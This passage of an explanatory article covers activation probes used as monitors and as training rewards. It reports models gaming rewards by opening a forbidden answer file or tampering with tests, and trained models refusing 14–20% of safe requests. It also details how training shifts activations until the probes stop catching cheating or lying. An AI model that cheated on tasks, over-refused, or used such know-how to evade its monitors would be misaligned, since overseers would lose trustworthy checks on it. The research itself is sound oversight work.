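A claim about what a model believes or intends needs the third. Suppose a probe can read "14 days" from the chatbot's activations while the chatbot writes "60 days". This doesn't show that the chatbot knew the right limit and lied. The policy is in its instructions, so its activations should contain some trace of the number simply because it processed the text. The evidence would be stronger if changing this representation also changed the chatbot's answers to related questions, such as the last date a customer can return the headphones. It would then be reasonable to say that the chatbot represents the limit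 as 14 days, but not clear whether it used that representation when it wrote the wrong number, or failed to retrieve it and made an ordinary mistake. To find out, researchers would have to trace how the reply came about, and for deception they also lack labels they can be sure of to test their conclusions against. Until they can do this, a high score justifies investigating the reply, but not accusing the model of lying.

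## What happens when users or training push against a probe

Most of the error rates given so far come from texts that nobody wrote with the probe in mind. Suppose the shop's probe catches 90% of the replies that contradict its policy, and the 10% it misses are phrased in a similar way. The developer then trains the chatbot to please customers and penalises every flagged reply. Bad replies with that phrasing keep their full reward, so they become more common. Once they make up 60% of the bad replies, the probe misses 60%, even though its weights haven't changed. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once it becomes a target.

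A probe on the chatbot's own activations calculates w·f(x) + b, where x is the text and f is the chatbot's processing of it. Users can change only x. The probe that Blandfort and Graham (2025) tested in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* often failed on text written to fool it, as LLM evaluators have, including those in Anthropic's earlier systems. Training changes f, so the same text can get a different score afterwards. A separate LLM evaluator doesn't have this second weakness, because the chatbot's training doesn't change how the evaluator reads a given text. That training can mislead the evaluator only by changing what the chatbot writes.

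### A score in the reward, or a gradient through the probe

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. The simplest way to use a probe is to subtract its score:

total reward = task reward − λ · score

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training treats the score as a plain number, as it would a judge's verdict, and uses it only to decide which attempts to make more or less likely.

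A developer can also send gradients through the probe. A gradient gives how a small change in each of the model's weights would affect the score, so training can lower a text's score without changing the text. In the earlier example, the token "60" had the activation (1.8, 0, 0.8), and w·x + b was 3.5. Moving the activation opposite to w, to (0.2, 0.8, 0.4), lowers that to −0.7. The reply still promises 60 days, but the probe no longer flags that token.

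Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate the two effects. Averaged over the model's attempts, the gradient of the penalty is

score × (gradient of the text's log-probability) + (gradient of the same text's score)

Using the score as a plain reward keeps only the first term. This removes the direct pressure on the activations, but they can still change because every update to the model's weights also affects how it processes text. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model prevents this. The copy has to read every attempt, so this is a reader-model probe and requires an extra forward pass.

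Probes are attractive as rewards because they can score every token, while a judge usually gives one verdict on a finished answer. In one experiment, Fel and colleagues penalize each token for its own harm and the harm that follows it, with later harm counting for less. If three tokens score 0, 0 and 4, and each step of delay halves the penalty, the penalties are 1, 2 and 4. The training signal then gives some indication of where an answer started to go wrong.

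### Training a model to correct its own claims

Goodfire's first study of this kind, *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), aimed to reduce invented facts in long answers by Gemma-3-12B-IT. One pair of probes finds factual claims and flags the doubtful ones. In a separate context, the model then maintains, retracts or corrects each flagged claim. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and those scores go into the reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, supplied the labels for the probes.

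The complete system produced 58% fewer invented claims than the original model. Prasad and colleagues divide this into three parts:

- 10 points came from the trained model inventing less in the first place.
- 35 points came from putting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more careful.
- 13 points came from the corrections and retractions themselves.

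The system also wrote 32 versions of each correction and used the probes to choose one. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model showed a reduction of about 31%, so roughly half of the headline figure doesn't depend on training against a probe.

Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, including the extra forward pass. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much.

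During training, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in *Don't Fight Backprop*, explains that it should be easier for the model to learn to stop inventing things than to produce text that misleads a probe on a copy it can't alter. To check whether the probes still worked on the trained model, Prasad and colleagues ran them on its activations instead of the frozen copy's and used them to choose among the 32 corrections again. Gemini judged about as many of the chosen corrections successful as before.

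That result is encouraging, but it comes from a single training run and tests only how the probes rank corrections. If training had lowered every score by the same amount, the ranking would be unchanged, but a monitor with a fixed threshold would have started to miss cases.

### Discouraging cheating

In Goodfire's November paper, Fel and colleagues test the harder case, where the task rewards the behaviour that the probe penalises. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to solve a puzzle by combining given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gives only a range containing the target. A second file contains the exact number, and the instructions forbid the model to open it.

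A solution that takes n attempts earns 0.8 + 0.2/n points, so the maximum is 1. At first, the model opened the file in about 15% of runs. Within ten updates of ordinary training, it opened the file in every run, and honest solutions disappeared.

To discourage this, Fel and colleagues compared the highest probe score in each run with the average for its group of 32 runs. They subtracted 0.4 points from the reward for each standard deviation above the average and added 0.4 for each one below. Suppose one run opens the file, solves the puzzle at once and scores 1.5 standard deviations above average. Its reward falls from 1 to 0.4. An honest run that needs two attempts and scores 0.5 below average goes from 0.9 to 1.1, so it now gets the higher reward.

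Every version of the penalty nearly eliminated peeking and raised honest solutions to between 96% and 98%. A penalty based on a random direction in the activations did not have this effect, so the improvement depended on what the probe measured. The improvement carried over to chess puzzles that the models had not trained on, where the model with ordinary training opened a forbidden answer file 99% of the time and the models trained with penalties did so at most 0.4% of the time.

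Two features of the experiment made success easier. The target was always the lowest number in the range, and a run that had merely learned this counted as honest. The model therefore had a simple, permitted way to earn full marks, which real tasks often lack. The penalty shrinks when the rewards in a group are nearly equal, and it would vanish if all 32 runs cheated and succeeded at once, so it has to take effect before every run cheats.

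Fel and colleagues then tested whether the original probe still worked. They also trained two other models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to stop giving harmful answers. The table compares the two ways of using a probe.

| Experiment | Original probe before training | Original probe, score only | Original probe, gradients | Refitted probe, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden file (balanced accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
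| Harmful answers (AUROC) | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

With gradients, the model stopped cheating, but the original probe for the forbidden file became little better than guessing. A developer who looked only at behaviour would not have noticed that the probe had got worse. In a longer run on harmful answers, the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. A new probe worked well in each case, so the activations still held the information, but in a different form.

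These tests used texts that the trained models did not write. For the forbidden file, Fel and colleagues passed the untrained model's runs through the trained model, presumably because a model that no longer cheats produces few examples of cheating. The refitted probe can therefore recognise the old kind of cheating, but the tests do not show whether it would recognise a new kind that emerged during training.

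Training on the probe's score alone, or computing that score on a frozen copy of the model, didn't guarantee good behaviour either. In training to reduce harmful answers, a reward computed on a frozen copy cut a standard harmfulness score from about 0.7 to 0.01, but the trained models refused 14% to 20% of safe requests. After much longer training, they produced long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the probe scored as harmless.

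The models in the study had at most 32 billion parameters. Booth writes in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that they are roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Thomas Fel told Booth that larger models should represent concepts more cleanly, which would help the method. Fel and colleagues leave open whether the results hold at frontier scale.

### When a plain penalty is enough

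Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that training against a probe can fail even when no gradients pass through it, whereas the Goodfire results suggest that a probe mostly survives under that condition. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems in which it could get full marks by interfering with the tests, and subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a probe fired. Most of the ten runs still ended in cheating. The model first exploited errors that the probe already made. Later its activations shifted, so that the same text scored lower on the trained model than on the original. Wong and colleagues note that this contradicts earlier work by Taufeeque and colleagues, in which ordinary reward penalties did not have this effect.

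Their scoring rules show why a probe's initial accuracy is a poor guide. A cheating answer earns 3.5 points, and the penalty is 3. Suppose a monitor is right 90% of the time and its errors are random. The average reward for cheating is then

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and averages 1.25 points after accounting for false alarms, so honesty is the better strategy unless the model finds a kind of cheating that the monitor catches less than 75% of the time. If the monitor's errors are random, there is no such kind of cheating to find, so simulated monitors with random errors and 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

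The problem persisted with LLM judges. Training against one judge reduced its accuracy by 43%. It also reduced the accuracy of three other judges that were not used in training by 30% to 34%, so most of the weaknesses the model had learned to exploit were common to all four. More capable judges lost less accuracy.

Part of the disagreement with Goodfire may come from how easily the models could succeed without cheating. In the number puzzle, the model could learn to solve almost everything without cheating, while Qwen3-4B started out solving only about 20% of the programming problems. Wong and colleagues found that easier problems reduced cheating even without a monitor. They also trained for 400 steps, while Goodfire's table for the number puzzle stops at 150.

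Discarding flagged attempts instead of penalising them prevented the shift in activations, though in some runs the model still learned to cheat in ways the probe didn't detect. Penalties high enough to suppress cheating tended to shift the activations most.

FAR.AI had reached a similarly conditional result with lie detectors. Its summary, *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), lists three conditions under which training with a detector reduced deception:

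- The detector catches a high share of lies.
- The model learns from answers collected in advance, not from its own fresh attempts.
- Training strongly penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour.

Outside these conditions, training could teach the model to evade the detector rather than stop lying. The first condition matches the arithmetic above, since lying is rewarded on average if the detector misses it often enough. The other two limit how far the model can search for lies the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave's *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) examines a case in which the detector mainly tracked whether an answer was true but also responded to irrelevant cues, which training can exploit.

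### The argument over using probes in training

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, note that critics call training against interpretability tools "The Most Forbidden Technique". The critics object that developers need a check that the model's training hasn't influenced. If the shop penalises its chatbot with the only probe it has, fewer replies may be flagged because the replies improved or because the probe got worse at detecting bad ones, and the shop can't tell which from the scores alone.

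Goodfire's researchers accept that training on a probe can damage monitoring. The Cognitive Revolution reports that two of the company's leaders consider the methods immature and probably unsuitable for frontier models today. Fel and colleagues argue that the damage takes recognisable forms that a suitable new probe can detect. They also argue that other kinds of training can damage monitoring, so developers can't assume a probe will keep working just because they never train on it.

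Wehner and Fritz found some evidence for that last point. They trained Gemma-3-1B to prefer the less toxic of two replies, and varied how they chose the preferred reply. The table shows the share of toxic replies, which was 23% before training, and the AUROC of probes that were not used to train the model.

| What chose the preferred reply | Toxic replies afterwards | Held-back probes | Newly trained probes |
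|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Training on the text classifier damaged the probes more than training on a probe did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on probe-based preferences favors keeping the features that the probe reads. But they ran each version once and warn that the results are noisy. Fel and colleagues saw no comparable damage when they trained on an LLM judge's preferences about harmful answers. The AUROC of their original probe ended within 0.01 of its starting value.

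### Holding back separate probes

A developer can train on one probe and hold others back for checking. The table above is the most direct test of this idea, and the held-back probes did well. Wehner and Fritz also tried sending gradients through the probe while training on toxic comments. The held-back probes then scored 0.94 to 0.95, compared with 0.96 after the same training without a probe penalty. That loss is small, but the penalty reduced the share of toxic replies only from 38% to 35%, so the held-back probes might do worse under a stronger penalty.

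Holding a probe back doesn't make its errors independent. Two probes trained on similar examples may miss the same cases, as the four LLM judges did. Reading a different layer isn't enough either. When Fel and colleagues sent gradients through a probe on layer 19, the original probes on other layers lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards. A held-back probe also loses its independence if the developer trains several versions of a model and keeps the one the probe flags least, because this favours versions that the probe happens to get wrong.

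Training a new probe afterwards has worked better. It restored most or all of the lost accuracy in Goodfire's language-model experiments, and Wehner and Fritz conclude that it makes large sets of held-back probes mostly unnecessary. It becomes harder if the developer then trains against the new probe too and repeats the cycle. Fel and colleagues studied this in a very small network by repeatedly removing whichever direction currently represented an unwanted feature. With 20 or more training steps between removals, the feature came back in a form that a linear probe could read. With ten or fewer, a linear probe found almost nothing, but a small neural network could still read the feature nearly perfectly.

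The unwanted feature was still encoded as a product with another feature. Suppose the unwanted feature u and an ordinary feature c are each 1 or −1, and the activation contains c and u × c. Multiplying these two values gives u.

| u | c | Activation (c, u × c) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| 1 | −1 | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | 1 | (1, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, 1) |

The average activation is (0, 0) whether u is 1 or −1, and no weighted sum separates the first two rows from the last two. Adding the two numbers and squaring the result separates them, because it gives 4 when u is 1 and 0 when u is −1. A probe with squared terms, like the one Oldfield and colleagues built, could read u. Fel and colleagues found little sign of this kind of encoding in the models they trained on harmful answers, where a small neural network beat a refitted linear probe by only 0.02 to 0.04.

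Refitting the probe also requires labels, which a log can provide for the forbidden file but not for hidden deception. If training has changed how the model represents a lie, the old examples may no longer be suitable for refitting the probe.
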